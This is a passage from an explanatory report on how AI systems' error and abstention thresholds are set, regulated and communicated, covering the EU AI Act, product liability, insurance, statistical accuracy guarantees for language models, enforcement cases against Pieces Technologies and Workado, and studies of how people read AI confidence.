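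| 50 | Provider and deployer | Tell people they are dealing with an AI system; mark or label certain AI-generated content | Whether to give an error rate |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain, on request, the role of an Annex III system in a decision that seriously affects someone, and the decision's main elements | Whether the cut-off is a main element |

None of these articles contains an accuracy figure. Article 9 comes closest by requiring the provider to define thresholds before testing, but the provider chooses them. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider also checks its own compliance before selling the system, though an authority can demand the documents later. The provider of a credit-scoring system therefore decides how much risk of wrongly refusing a loan is acceptable, and may never have to defend that decision to anyone outside the company.

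The Act also doesn't clearly define "accuracy", according to aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers. At the German hospital, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90% or 53%, depending on whether patients without a result were counted. A provider that declared only the 90% would arguably satisfy Article 15, but a hospital planning its appointments would need the other figure too. Article 13 helps a little because it requires the provider to describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, which surely include undilated pupils.

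Staff who rarely see a wrong answer have little reason to keep checking, so they may miss the few that get through. Article 14 of the Act addresses this risk, which a high threshold may make worse. It requires that staff be able to notice and override errors, but it can't ensure that they do so on a busy ward.

The Act gives the least information to people affected by a system. An applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 86 only if no other EU law already gives that right, as consumer credit and data protection rules often do. If IDx-DR misses a patient's eye disease, the patient has no claim under Article 86, because the article covers the uses listed in Annex III, not medical devices.

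Whether the hospital's chatbot is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to do. If it is meant to advise patients on drug combinations, it is probably a medical device and high-risk. If the provider presents it as a general information service, little more than Article 50 may apply, and the hospital need only make clear that patients are talking to a machine. The person who published 1,000 AI answers about medicines with a threshold of zero would probably have to label the pages as AI-generated, unless somebody had reviewed them and taken editorial responsibility. Readers would not learn from the label that about one page in five was wrong.

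### When moving a threshold makes a hospital a provider

Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, a retinopathy system that gives each eye a score from 0 to 5. Its manufacturer treats a score above 2 as more than mild disease. Among the hospital's patients, this cut-off had a sensitivity of only 70%, so the researchers calculated the effect of referring everyone with a score above 0.1.

Sensitivity would rise to 94% and specificity would fall from 94% to 69%. The hospital would send 766 patients to an ophthalmologist instead of 369. Between five and six people would go needlessly for each extra case found, which seems a fair price when a missed case can mean blindness. (The researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients on whom they measured it, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.)

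Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's testing, documentation and declarations. The Act defines a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

On this definition, the answer depends mostly on which cut-offs the manufacturer had already assessed. If it had tested RetCAD at cut-offs from 0.1 to 2 and declared the accuracy at each, a hospital that chose 0.1 would only be using a setting. If it had assessed only a cut-off of 2, a hospital that changed it to 0.1 would make the declared sensitivity and specificity false. That arguably affects compliance with Article 15, even though the new setting finds more disease.

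The hospital could reply that it had not changed the software, since RetCAD would still produce the same scores and the hospital would only have decided which patients to refer. This argument is fairly strong when the software shows staff the score, but weak when someone has to alter the software to change what appears on the screen. A hospital is therefore legally safest with a supplier whose software reports a score or a confidence and leaves the decision to the hospital. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and including an example about thresholds would settle a question that many deployers will face.

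Until then, a cautious hospital lawyer might advise leaving the cut-off at 2. In the German study, that cut-off would have missed 13 patients with severe disease instead of two. A rule meant to stop untested changes would then keep in place a setting that fits the hospital's patients badly.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, makes it somewhat easier to take over the provider's role. The original provider must give the new one its documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that sells a general chatbot could put this in its terms. A hospital that then used the chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first would have to work out the chatbot's error rates on its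 own.

### Dates and missing standards

The same regulation postponed most of the duties described above.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, on telling people about AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
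| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Article 50 kept its original date, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The only exception is the extra four months for marking content from systems already on sale.

The amendments did not postpone Article 86, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not take effect until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably fail.

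Other high-risk systems already on sale before the new dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers another reason to leave a threshold alone. If a lender's supplier retunes an old scoring system in 2028, the whole system may come under the Act, while a competitor that keeps a worse setting stays outside it. The Commission may also exempt medical devices and other regulated products from parts of Articles 9 to 15 where existing product law protects people equally well. It has until August 2027 to specify where.

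Missing harmonised standards were a main reason for the delay. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the Act. Such a standard could add what Article 15 lacks, such as a minimum sensitivity for retinopathy screening or a rule that providers declare coverage along with accuracy. As of July 2026, the European Union still described the standards as delayed. They will have other gaps to fill, because *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the rest of Article 15 too.

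*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. On thresholds, the problem is closer to the opposite, because in 2028 a provider will have to declare an accuracy level but, unless the standards arrive, will have no guidance on whether 75% is enough.

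### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Courts affect risk thresholds by making someone pay for errors, though they don't set a specific number. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline did not allow claims after travel, as another page of its website explained. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and claimed the reduction, but the airline refused it.

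In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. According to the tribunal, the airline had suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of it against another.

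The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but it left open what would have been enough. The airline had given the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. An airline that could show a tested threshold and a low error rate might have a better defence.

Moffatt could sue because the chatbot gave a false answer. If it had replied "I don't know, please call us", Moffatt would have had no false statement to complain about, even if the call had taken two hours.

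### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. The father could claim under it if a defective chatbot caused a bleed, but Moffatt and the refused loan applicant would have to rely on other law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

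A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One wrong answer doesn't prove this, since nobody can expect a chatbot to be right every time. A court would have to decide how often patients may expect it to be wrong, and what the provider told them would influence the answer. (False claims about accuracy can also break advertising law.)

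It is also uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. In 2021, the CJEU ruled on a case against an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. A provider could argue that its chatbot's advice on ibuprofen is information, like the newspaper's. The patient would answer that software produced the advice, and that a threshold set too low is a fault in the software. The patient's argument seems better, because the chatbot's setting produces mistakes at a predictable rate, while the newspaper printed one mistake.

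Injured people get some help proving their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's accuracy duties could well count as such rules, but they don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, so for nearly two years patients will have to rely on older device law.

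Under product liability law, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can be liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that moves a threshold could therefore take on the manufacturer's liability as well as the provider's paperwork under the AI Act.

### Insurance that prices the threshold

An insurer can turn the uncertain cost of future lawsuits into a price that a hospital knows in advance. In *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), Dimitris Bertsimas and Agni Orfanoudaki modelled a contract covering a yes-or-no classifier, using breast cancer detection as an example. Insurers usually price a doctor's malpractice cover from past claims. For an algorithm, they can measure error rates on test data before selling the policy and estimate the losses from missed cancers and false alarms.

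Suppose one in 100 of the hospital chatbot's wrong answers leads to a successful claim, with an average payment of $20,000. Each wrong answer then costs an insurer $200 on average. Suppose also that each unanswered question costs the hospital $30 in nurse time. The table applies these costs to the 1,000 questions used earlier.

| Policy | Wrong answers | Premium that covers claims | Cost of nurses | Total |
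|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 210 | $42,000 | $0 | $42,000 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 105 | $21,000 | $4,500 | $25,500 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 30 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |

The hospital would choose a threshold of 0.9 without a regulator requiring it, but only if the premium depends on the threshold. If the insurer charged every hospital the same $20,000, the hospital would save $12,000 in nurses' time by letting the system answer every question, and the insurer would pay for the errors.

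Insurers also have reason to demand more caution than the average loss suggests. Unlike a single doctor, a model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, so an insurer that covers those hospitals could face hundreds of claims at once. It might therefore charge extra for answers given below a certain confidence, or refuse to cover them. The insurer would then have set a confidence threshold based on its own solvency rather than on the harm to patients.

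### Should whoever pays for errors set the threshold?

Letting the organisation that is liable for an AI system's mistakes decide how many to risk works only if it pays for most of them and also bears the losses from unanswered questions. Often it does neither. When it does both, it seems fair to let it decide, and it has a motive to choose carefully.

Suppose a wrong answer from an airline's chatbot makes a customer miss a flight and lose $650. If the chatbot abstains, the customer loses $20 worth of time waiting on the phone, and the airline pays an employee $8 to answer. Ignoring any benefit from a correct answer, the threshold formula gives 1 − 28/650, or about 0.96, counting both the customer's and the airline's costs. The airline counts only its own $8 and the errors it has to pay for.

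| Share of customers who claim and win | Airline's average cost per error | Threshold that suits the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $6.50 | 0 (answer everything) |
| 5% | $32.50 | 0.75 |
| 29% | $186 | 0.96 |
| 100% | $650 | 0.99 |

Few people go to a tribunal over $650, so the airline's threshold will usually be too low. But if the airline had to pay for every error, it would set the threshold too high. At a confidence of 0.97, the expected cost of errors from answering is $19.50, which is less than the $28 that abstaining costs the airline and the customer together. The airline would still abstain, because abstaining costs it only $8.

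The airline chooses the right threshold when customers recover about 29% of their losses, because it also bears 29% of the cost of abstaining ($8 out of $28). Only the ratio between the costs affects the threshold, so it should be set by someone who bears the same share of both costs. Someone who pays the full cost of errors but nothing for waiting will be too cautious.

Doctors seem to respond to liability in this way. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 specialists in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance was expensive, and 93% reported practising defensive medicine. In the previous three years, 42% had restricted their practice, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complex problems, which is similar to an AI system answering "I don't know". The doctors were describing their own behaviour during a dispute over insurance costs, so they may have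 exaggerated, but the direction matches the formula's prediction.

IDx-DR seems to be a natural test of whether liability makes a system abstain too often. Its manufacturer accepts liability in place of the clinicians who use it, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The manufacturer pays if the system misses a case, but somebody else pays for the specialist who sees a patient without a result, so the manufacturer may have an incentive to make the system reject too many photographs. In the German study, however, the system gave a result for 1,145 patients, only slightly fewer than the 1,217 whose photographs ophthalmologists could grade, so poor photographs explain most of the abstentions.

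Money also can't make up for some losses. If a court orders a hospital to pay for a stroke caused by a wrong answer, the hospital can treat the payment as a business expense. But the father may not think any sum makes the risk acceptable, and the hospital's willingness to pay doesn't mean he consented to that risk.

Liability works better alongside a limit on abstention. A regulator could require the airline to connect a customer to an employee within ten minutes whenever the chatbot abstains, which would reduce the customer's loss and make the airline pay more of the cost. It could also require a hospital to report how many patients got no answer and how old or ill they were. Courts can't easily collect such figures, because people who sue have usually received a wrong answer. The 571 German patients without a result would have had nothing to sue over, although more than 100 of them had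 the disease.

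## What a stated accuracy guarantee promises

An insurer that prices a threshold and a regulator that limits errors both need to know how often a chatbot will be wrong next year. Test results alone don't establish this, because a different sample of questions would have produced a different error rate. A guarantee is a statistical statement that an error rate stays below a limit under stated conditions, with an allowance for chance variation in the sample.

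### From test questions to a threshold

Suppose the hospital's board wants at most 10% of the chatbot's answers to be wrong. The hospital can find a threshold that comes with a guarantee as follows:

1. Collect questions like those patients will ask, with known answers, that nobody used to build or tune the chatbot.
2. Run the chatbot on them and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was correct.
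3. For each of a few thresholds listed in advance, count the answers and the errors.
4. Add a margin for sample size to each error rate, and choose the lowest threshold at which the total is within 10%.

This works even if the confidence scores aren't calibrated, as long as they rank the answers reasonably well, because the hospital counts the errors itself.

Say the hospital tests 1,000 questions and gets exactly the results of the earlier example. At a threshold of 0.5, 105 of 850 answers are wrong (12.4%), which is already too many. At 0.9, 30 of 600 are wrong (5%). A simple formula for the margin, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

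upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ)/(2n))

where n is the number of answers and γ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is above the bound. With n = 600 and γ = 0.05, the margin is 5 percentage points and the bound is just under 10%, so the threshold passes.

But the hospital considered three thresholds (0, 0.5 and 0.9), and each was another chance to get a lucky sample. The usual correction divides γ by three, which raises the bound to 10.8%, and the threshold fails. The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities instead of a general inequality, gives a bound of 7.2% after the same correction, so the threshold passes again. Sample size matters even more, since three errors in 60 answers is also a 5% error rate, but the Clopper-Pearson bound is then 12.4%, even for a single threshold.

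Without the margin, a method can often exceed its error limits. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) reports simulations of a method that picks its thresholds by comparing observed error rates directly with the limits. In one set of simulations, this method exceeded at least one of its two limits in 49.5% to 77.3% of runs, depending on how much the classes overlapped. The paper's own method, which requires stronger evidence, did so in at most 0.5% of runs.

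Published guarantees can contain a similar flaw. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier method misses its error target. That method scans all the thresholds and picks the one that lets through the most answers while the sample still passes. Because the observed error rate rises and falls across thresholds, the scan can pick one where the rate is low by chance. The paper's corrected method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and searches only a limited distance beyond it.

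### The guarantees as formulas

Conformal prediction is a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one. Its guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is a new question, Y is its correct answer, C(X) is the set the system returns, and α is the accepted chance that the set misses the correct answer. The probability P covers the luck of the test sample as well as that of the new question.

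An example with 99 test questions and α = 0.1 shows why this works. For each question, the developer scores how implausible the correct answer is according to the model, then sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest as a cut-off. The set for a new question contains every answer with a score at or below the cut-off. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The correct answer therefore has a 90% chance of being in the set. The guarantee also holds for a poor model, but its sets are larger.

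A hospital might decide to show patients an answer only when the set contains a single answer. The guarantee doesn't apply to those answers taken alone. If 900 of 1,000 sets contain the correct answer and 400 of the sets contain a single answer, all 100 misses could be among those 400, and a quarter of the answers patients see would be wrong.

The selective classification guarantee covers the answers a system actually gives:

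P(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where R(t) = P(E = 1 | U ≤ t)

Here U is the system's uncertainty about an answer, and t is the threshold chosen from the test questions. The system answers when U is at or below t. E is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and R(t) is the error rate among answers to future questions. α is the limit on that rate, and δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky sample of test questions led to a threshold whose error rate exceeds α. If no threshold passes, the system answers nothing, which still satisfies the guarantee.

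Suppose 100 hospitals each test their own sample, with α and δ both set to 5%. On average, at most five of them will have a true error rate above 5%. The guarantee of Wang, Ye and colleagues instead limits the average error rate over all the samples a hospital might have drawn. Half the hospitals could then have an error rate of 2% and the other half 8%, if they all answered equally many questions. A hospital usually calibrates once and keeps the result, so the guarantee with δ is more useful to it.

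### Seven models with a 5% limit

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, applied the selective guarantee to seven open models, none among today's best. They had each model answer every question ten times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. They split the questions in half at random, chose a threshold on one half and measured errors on the other, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives results for four models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with a limit of 5% and Clopper-Pearson bounds. The last two columns cover only the splits in which a threshold passed.

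| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Splits with no passing threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 0 | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 18.2% | 0 | 65.5% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 0 | 39.1% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 86 | 4.1% | 5.5% |

For Qwen, the method cut the error rate by about three-quarters but left a third of the questions unanswered. Vicuna answered nothing in 86 of the 100 splits. In the other 14, it answered about one question in 25, and its average error rate was above the limit. This can happen even with a valid guarantee, because the 86 splits with no answers count as successes and the failures are concentrated in the few splits that produce a threshold.

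The experiments also used a less strict test than the proof. The proof divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, but in the experiments Dong and Shinnou used the full δ for every score they observed. They justify this as testing the thresholds in a fixed order, a recognised alternative that requires stopping at the first threshold that fails. Their published procedure continues testing after a failure.

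The meaning of an accuracy guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. On TriviaQA, where models write their own answers, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as correct if a program rated its similarity to the reference answer at 0.6 or more. The guarantee limits how many answers fail that test. A program of this kind might well accept "Stop eating two hours before the operation" when the reference answer is "Stop eating six hours before the operation", because the two sentences are very similar. If the program accepts a fifth of all wrong answers, a measured error rate of 5% means a true error rate of 6.25%.

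A supplier could truthfully advertise Vicuna's error limit without mentioning that the model hardly ever answers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call such a system "vacuously safe". They propose that a certificate promise a minimum coverage as well as an error limit, and that the method issue no certificate if it can't support both.

### Dangerous drug pairs called safe

A single error rate can also hide the kind of mistake that matters most. Suppose patients ask the hospital's chatbot about 1,000 pairs of medicines, of which 950 are safe together and 50 are dangerous. The chatbot identifies five of the dangerous pairs and calls the other 995 pairs safe. Its error rate is only 4.5%, even though it misses 45 of the 50 dangerous pairs.

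The system is then right 95.5% of the time. Its "dangerous" answers are always right, and its "safe" answers are right 95.5% of the time. Yet patients have received the answer "safe" for 45 of the 50 dangerous pairs. To prevent this, a hospital has to limit the error rate among dangerous pairs, which requires including enough of them in the test.

Limiting only that rate allows too many errors of the opposite kind, since a chatbot could meet the limit by calling every pair dangerous. Rava and Gang show this with COMPAS data, American records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. A standard method that had to classify everyone kept one kind of error below 25% in most of 1,000 random splits of the data. The other kind, which it did not limit, was well above 25%.

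Their own method may leave some people unclassified. Among those it classifies, it guarantees with 95% probability that both error rates are at most 25%. This guarantee still holds if the classes become more or less common, for example if dangerous pairs become twice as frequent. It might not hold if new drugs made the dangerous pairs harder to recognise.

The guarantee requires more abstention. In a simulation with moderate overlap between the classes and a 10% limit on each type of error, the method left 42.2% of cases undecided. A rule based on the true distributions would have left 19.4% undecided, so more than half of the abstentions occurred because the method had to learn from a sample.

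### When a tenth of the users becomes half

Suppose a system is right in 95% of its answers overall, but in only 70% of its answers to a tenth of its users, perhaps patients who write in a second language. Of every 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and 30 of those are among the 100 that go to these patients. The overall figure is true, but these patients have a three in ten chance of a wrong answer, compared with about one in 45 (20 in 900) for everyone else.

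The hospital then opens a clinic in another part of the city, and the group grows from a tenth of users to half. Overall accuracy falls to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 97.8%, or 83.9%, and the number of wrong answers per 1,000 rises from 50 to 161, even though the chatbot is unchanged and as accurate for each group as before. Overall accuracy drops below 90% once the group exceeds about 28% of users.

The mathematics was right, but the original guarantee no longer applies because it assumed that new questions would resemble the test questions. The German hospital that used IDx-DR without eye drops had a similar experience with coverage. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes tuning thresholds on held-out questions but expressly claims no formal guarantee if conditions change.

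A hospital that had tested both groups separately could have calculated the 83.9% from the new mix of users before opening the clinic, provided that accuracy within each group stayed the same. Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, and Liu and colleagues worked out what it takes to certify a system under it. Their method estimates errors from marked questions in the old population and coverage from unmarked questions in the new one. Certifying a promise closer to the best the system can do takes more marked questions. In simulations, halving the gap between the promise and that best roughly quadrupled the number needed.

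Liu and colleagues also ran 1,024 simulated settings. When the method was given the exact change in the population, it issued a certificate in 583 of them. When it had to estimate the change, it issued only eight. Neither version violated its guarantee, while a method that used the observed figures without adjustment clearly did so in 662 settings. On real data, where the questions moved from Wikipedia articles to news stories, the method issued no certificates. Liu and colleagues also prove that if only a limit on how far the mix has shifted is known, no amount of such data is enough in general.

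### Why no guarantee covers every individual

The hospital could calibrate a separate threshold for patients who write in a second language, then for older patients, then for those with kidney disease, but it would soon run out of marked questions. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of answers in a group are wrong, the hospital needs at least 59 answers from that group, all of them correct, so covering every group would take more than 60,000 marked questions.

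The limit of this process would be a promise for each question:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x

The only change from the conformal formula is the condition X = x, which fixes the question instead of averaging over all of them. As *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes, nobody can achieve this exactly with a finite sample unless they make strong assumptions. The reason is easiest to see with the father on the blood thinner:

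1. His exact question, with his age, his medicines and his kidney function, almost certainly isn't among the test questions.
2. The test results would therefore look the same whether the chatbot's answer to him is right or wrong.
3. A method that makes no assumptions has to keep its promise in both cases, and it can't tell them apart.
4. So it must abstain, or return a set so wide that it contains nearly every possible answer.
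5. The same is true of almost every other patient, so the method is useless.

Collecting more questions doesn't help by itself as long as each new patient differs from all the earlier ones. If we assume that similar questions have similar error rates, the results for other men on the same two drugs become evidence about the father. That assumption is often reasonable, but it is a claim about medicine and the chatbot, and a pharmacist may know of an exception that isn't in the test sample.

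Promising a level of accuracy for each individual question is equivalent to promising it on average under each of the infinitely many ways of weighting the questions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* describes a compromise between the individual and average promises, which is to keep the promise for a limited family of weightings based on features of the question. The father then gets a figure for questions like his, and somebody has to decide which features make questions alike.

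### A threshold of 0.9 without a 90% chance

A model's confidence score for a particular answer may look like the missing guarantee for that answer. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) asked 11 models to list the facts they needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each from 0 to 1. A model answered only if its average rating reached a threshold. The test was TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions.

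| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 88.8% |
| 0.9 | 87.6% | 89.7% |

If the ratings were calibrated, accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 would be at least 90%, and normally higher, but it was 89.7%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changed accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Şenol therefore treats the threshold as a setting that trades errors against coverage, not as a probability.

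The mismatch arose partly because the models rated the facts rather than the answer. A model that rates four facts at 1 and a fifth at 0.5 has an average of 0.9, so it answers even if the answer depends entirely on the fifth. A version that counted only the facts the model considered critical did no better, with an accuracy of 89.6%. Training a model to meet a requested accuracy doesn't guarantee the result either. RLEC's smaller model reached about 81% when the target was 90%.

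Şenol reports that the method cut wrong answers by 32.1% compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. Among the questions the models answered, the error rate fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, or about 21%. The rest of the improvement came from answering fewer questions.

### Pieces Technologies: fewer than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. According to the trade site Healthcare Dive, it advertised rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones. The two limits are equal. A hospital cannot tell from them what makes an error critical or severe, or whether the company counted per sentence, per summary or per patient.

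If the rate is per summary, somebody would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no critical errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. He alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It paid no penalty, and no court ruled on the dispute.

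The settlement, an Assurance of Voluntary Compliance, sets no maximum error rate. If Pieces advertises a measure of its software's output, it must explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it. It must also give customers documentation of the data or models behind each product, its intended use, its known limitations and how misuse could harm patients. A hospital could use this information to decide whether "critical" covers the errors it worries about. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year at Pieces's request.

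### Workado: 98% accurate on somebody else's text

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool that estimates whether an AI system wrote a text. The company claimed on its website that the tool was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, disputed both claims. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

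Workado took the 98.3% from the students' tests on academic text and never tested the model on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. The students had also published results for a non-academic mix of human and AI writing. Their best accuracy there was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The case also shows how easily people confuse different error rates. The model caught 53% of the AI-written texts, but the FTC's April 2025 announcement gave that figure as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official compared the tool to a coin toss. If half the texts in the test were AI-written and both published figures come from that test, the model also correctly identified about 96% of the human-written texts, while a coin toss would have identified only half of them.

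Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, which became final in August 2025, forbids the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must keep that evidence, including its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected uses. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

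The FTC's order against Workado requires much less disclosure than the EU AI Act, which will require providers of high-risk systems to declare their accuracy. Workado may advertise no accuracy figure at all. It must email its subscribers that it had claimed 98% accuracy and that, according to the FTC, it lacked proof, but the prescribed email includes neither the 74.5% nor the 53.2% figure.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) said Workado would also have to post a statement of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Neither the April draft, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), nor the final version contains this duty, although a definition in both still refers to a provision on public statements. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado publish its tools' accuracy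 and submit them to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying the existing terms were adequate. The FTC can demand the evidence behind any new figure Workado advertises, but a student whose teacher relies on the tool can't.

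## How to tell people about the threshold and its errors

Patients can misunderstand a correct accuracy figure, or a figure beside each answer that shows how sure the chatbot is. In experiments, these confidence figures have sometimes helped readers and sometimes led them to check answers less.

### How people read an AI system's confidence

People find it hard to tell from a chatbot's explanation whether its answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from three older models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answers were to be correct. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. The participants' ratings were higher for the right one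 only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence. Longer explanations raised it without making readers any better at spotting errors. Readers judged the answers more accurately in the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. But their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

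A warning may do more for readers who can check other sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web as they did so. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the AI answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". That group agreed with the AI less often than people who saw AI answers without such phrases (74.8% of the time versus 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% versus 63.9%). Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had smaller effects that may have been due to chance.

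Kim and colleagues added these phrases at random, so answers that expressed doubt were no more likely to be wrong than the others. Readers did better because they became more cautious about a system that was wrong half the time. (People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right.) With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same caution could lead people to reject many correct answers.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed people a model's real uncertainty estimates and found no gain in accuracy. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, again half of them wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw the uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting words raised agreement with the model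 from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw a score for each step opened links to check the answer about 32% of the time instead of 56%. One likely reason accuracy did not improve is that models' confidence estimates are often high for wrong answers.

A system can also show several possible answers and state how often such sets include the correct one, as conformal prediction does. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this in a randomised trial with 450 people, who identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or kinds of names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw conformal sets, which were shorter when the model was more confident. People with conformal sets did best on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%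 for those who always saw three answers. They also picked an answer from the set about as often as the sets were guaranteed to include the correct one.

Patients might not do as well as the participants in the study by Cresswell and colleagues, who got 20 practice examples and saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. On the emotion questions, the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, and participants would have done better if they had seen that choice and copied it. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports another large experiment, in which sets had some advantage for images unlike the model's training data but none for easy images.

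*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it is also unclear how a reader should use a set of answers. A patient who sees "six hours or eight hours" can fast for eight, but one who sees "safe or dangerous" about two medicines has learned no more than from "I don't know".

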